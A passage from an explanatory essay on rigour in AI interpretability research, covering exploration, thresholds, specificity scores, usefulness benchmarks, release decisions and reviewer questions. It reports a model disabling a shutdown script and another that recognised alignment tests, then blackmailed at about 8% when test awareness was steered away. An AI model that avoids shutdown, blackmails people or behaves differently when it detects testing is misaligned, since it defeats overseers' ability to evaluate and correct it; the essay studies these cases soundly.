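Neither side asks more than this of exploratory work. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* exempts work that generates hypotheses from its framework, and Forde and Paganini consider "explorimentation", poking around to see what happens, appropriate in the early stages. Knowing when to stop is harder. Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) recommends fixing the length of the exploration in advance and then testing the insight on something other than interpretability concepts. For example, "steering with this vector increases blackmail" is better evidence than "this feature seems to represent awareness of being tested". The team aims for two weeks of exploration but expects the best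 length to vary. *A Pragmatic Vision* also describes a project that wandered for a month or two before finding a direction in the activations associated with a model's assistant persona. A strict two-week limit could have ended that project too early.

### A published mechanism

Other people build on a published mechanism, so a mistake in it affects their work too. It helps to set numerical thresholds before the analysis. *Polymorphism Is Rotation* (2026) points out that a claim that misses such a threshold has failed in a specific way, and its author can't quietly replace it with a weaker one. The paper reports that its thresholds exposed a problem with one of its instruments, attribution patching, whose estimates were negatively correlated with the effects of actual patching near the end of training.

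The checks also have to distinguish the published description from the closest alternatives. Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*, imagine a neuron that makes a translation model choose the masculine form in Spanish. In the training data all doctors are men and all men are doctors, so the neuron could be responding to "doctor" or to "male". Only a response to "doctor" would be evidence of bias. Testing the neuron on a sentence that says the doctor is a woman can show which one it responds to.

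A component may also matter to everything the model does. Barez and colleagues measure this with a specificity score, which divides the effect of an intervention on the target behaviour by the sum of its effects on the target and a set of control behaviours, ignoring signs. If removing a head changes the target by 0.6 and three controls by 0.5, 0.5 and 0.4, the specificity is 0.6/2.0, or 0.3. Adding a control can lower the score but never raise it, so scores are comparable only between studies that use the same controls.

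### Judging a method by its usefulness

Google DeepMind's interpretability team prefers to judge methods mainly by how well they perform on practical tasks. It spent much of 2024 reducing the reconstruction error of SAEs but learned little from this about what SAEs were good for. It learned more from practical tests, in which its prediction that classifiers built on SAE features would cope better with unfamiliar data proved mostly false.

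The team also recommends trying the simplest method first. In one experiment, Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down before it finished a set of maths problems. The researchers read the model's written reasoning and suspected that it was confused about which instruction took priority. When they stated in the prompt that shutdown came first, the model always complied, so they didn't need to examine its activations.

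*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* takes the same pragmatic view but argues that a benchmark of usefulness can still produce false findings if it has no null model or uncertainty estimate. Lan and colleagues add that somebody has to define what "steers well" means, and that the chosen benchmark may miss cases that matter in use. Google DeepMind accepts much of this. It gives the example of a lie detector that catches only explicit admissions such as "I should lie now", which would do very well on a benchmark but fail to detect strategic deception.

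The two sides therefore disagree less than they seem to. A practical test can replace much of the error accounting if the claim is only that a vector reduces flattery on prompts like the ones tested. The test doesn't show why the vector works, and Barez and colleagues report that steering vectors from one dataset often work less well on related tasks.

### A decision to release a model

Interpretability has already influenced one safety assessment. According to Google DeepMind, Anthropic's existing alignment tests found no misaligned behaviour in Claude Sonnet 4.5 because the model had become good at recognising them. When Anthropic subtracted a steering vector for test awareness from the model's activations, the rate of misaligned behaviour rose to about 8%.

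That figure depends on the vector. Several other vectors also stopped the model from mentioning that it was being tested, but did not make it blackmail anyone. Steering can also disturb a model in unrelated ways, so the natural null comparison is a set of random vectors of the same size. Still, a warning needs less support than a reassurance. If the 8% were a side effect of the steering, acting on it would lead to some extra testing, whereas wrongly trusting the 0% could put a dangerous model into use.

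A reassuring result needs much more. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a model contains a circuit for deception, the researchers examine 30% of its computations, and their method finds 80% of the circuits in the part they examine. If the circuit is equally likely to be anywhere, they would miss it with probability 1 − 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.76. After a search that finds nothing, the odds that it exists are

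(0.1 / 0.9) × 0.76 = 0.084

which is a probability of 7.8%. The search has barely changed the original 10%. Examining everything would bring it down to 2.2%, provided that the 80% detection rate, probably measured on artificial models, also holds for this one.

Barez and colleagues want reports to state what was searched, for example "no deception circuit was found within nodes and edges with top-10% attribution scores". If the researchers searched a transcoder or other stand-in for the model, the claim applies only to the stand-in. Checks must also continue after release, because a steering vector can stop working without producing an error message.

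Barez and colleagues do not think that developers should wait for complete understanding before releasing a model, except perhaps in high-stakes uses. Money spent on interpretability can't be spent on behavioural tests and safeguards, which may reduce the risk more. The inequality for the value of a check also applies to these tests and safeguards.

### Missing theory and complete access

Physicists can predict many of their errors from theory. The muon collaboration knew from electromagnetism how the electric field would shift the frequency it measured, and roughly by how much. Forde and Paganini explain that in a search for new particles, the Standard Model also supplies the null hypothesis, so physicists can calculate how sensitive an analysis will be before they collect any data.

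Interpretability has no tested theory of this kind. Researchers cannot calculate how much a head's effect should change when they replace zero ablation with mean ablation, so they have to try both. Olah and Jermyn compare the situation to that of a nineteenth-century physicist trying to explain the Sun's energy, whose hypotheses would not have included nuclear physics. The lack of theory also makes Lyons's graded standard hard to apply, since nobody knows how surprising most proposed mechanisms are.

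Complete access to the network makes up for part of this. Anyone with the weights can copy the model, rerun it, change any activation and randomise any layer. An interpretability researcher can therefore check in minutes what an analysis reports when the effect is absent, which the muon collaboration could not do because it had no muons without an anomaly to put in its ring. Retraining a large model is still expensive.

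When analyses are easy to rerun, false discoveries also become more likely, since every extra analysis is another comparison, like the extra voxels in the salmon's scan. Particle physicists once had a similar problem, when they inspected every graph from every experiment by eye. *The Look-Elsewhere Effect in Searches for New Physics* quotes a warning from that time to expect "several 4σ and hundreds of 3σ fluctuations" every year. An interpretability researcher can at least have the computer log every analysis and report the total in the paper.

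### Questions to ask of any interpretability paper

Lan and colleagues want the field to agree on minimal guidelines, but they warn that passing a checklist can create a false sense of rigour. Researchers can tick off a check that was too lenient to catch a mistake, as Reblitz-Richardson's first automatic check was. A set of sound checks can also leave the claim untested. *Necessary, Decodable and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable* (2026) describes attention heads that pass all three tests in its title but fail a transfer test, so the results do not support a claim about the heads' role.

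The following questions are harder to answer with a tick. An exploratory paper can leave most of them open if it says so.

- What did the researchers measure, and does the abstract claim anything more?
- What does the same method report on a random network, or with shuffled labels?
- Has it detected a known effect of similar size in this model?
- How many features, layers, prompts and settings did the researchers try, and what happened in the ones they don't show?
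- Which reasonable change to the method would reverse the conclusion?
- What other explanation would have passed the same tests?
- How much of the model, and of the behaviour, does the analysis cover?
- What result would have made the researchers give up the claim, and did they say so beforehand?
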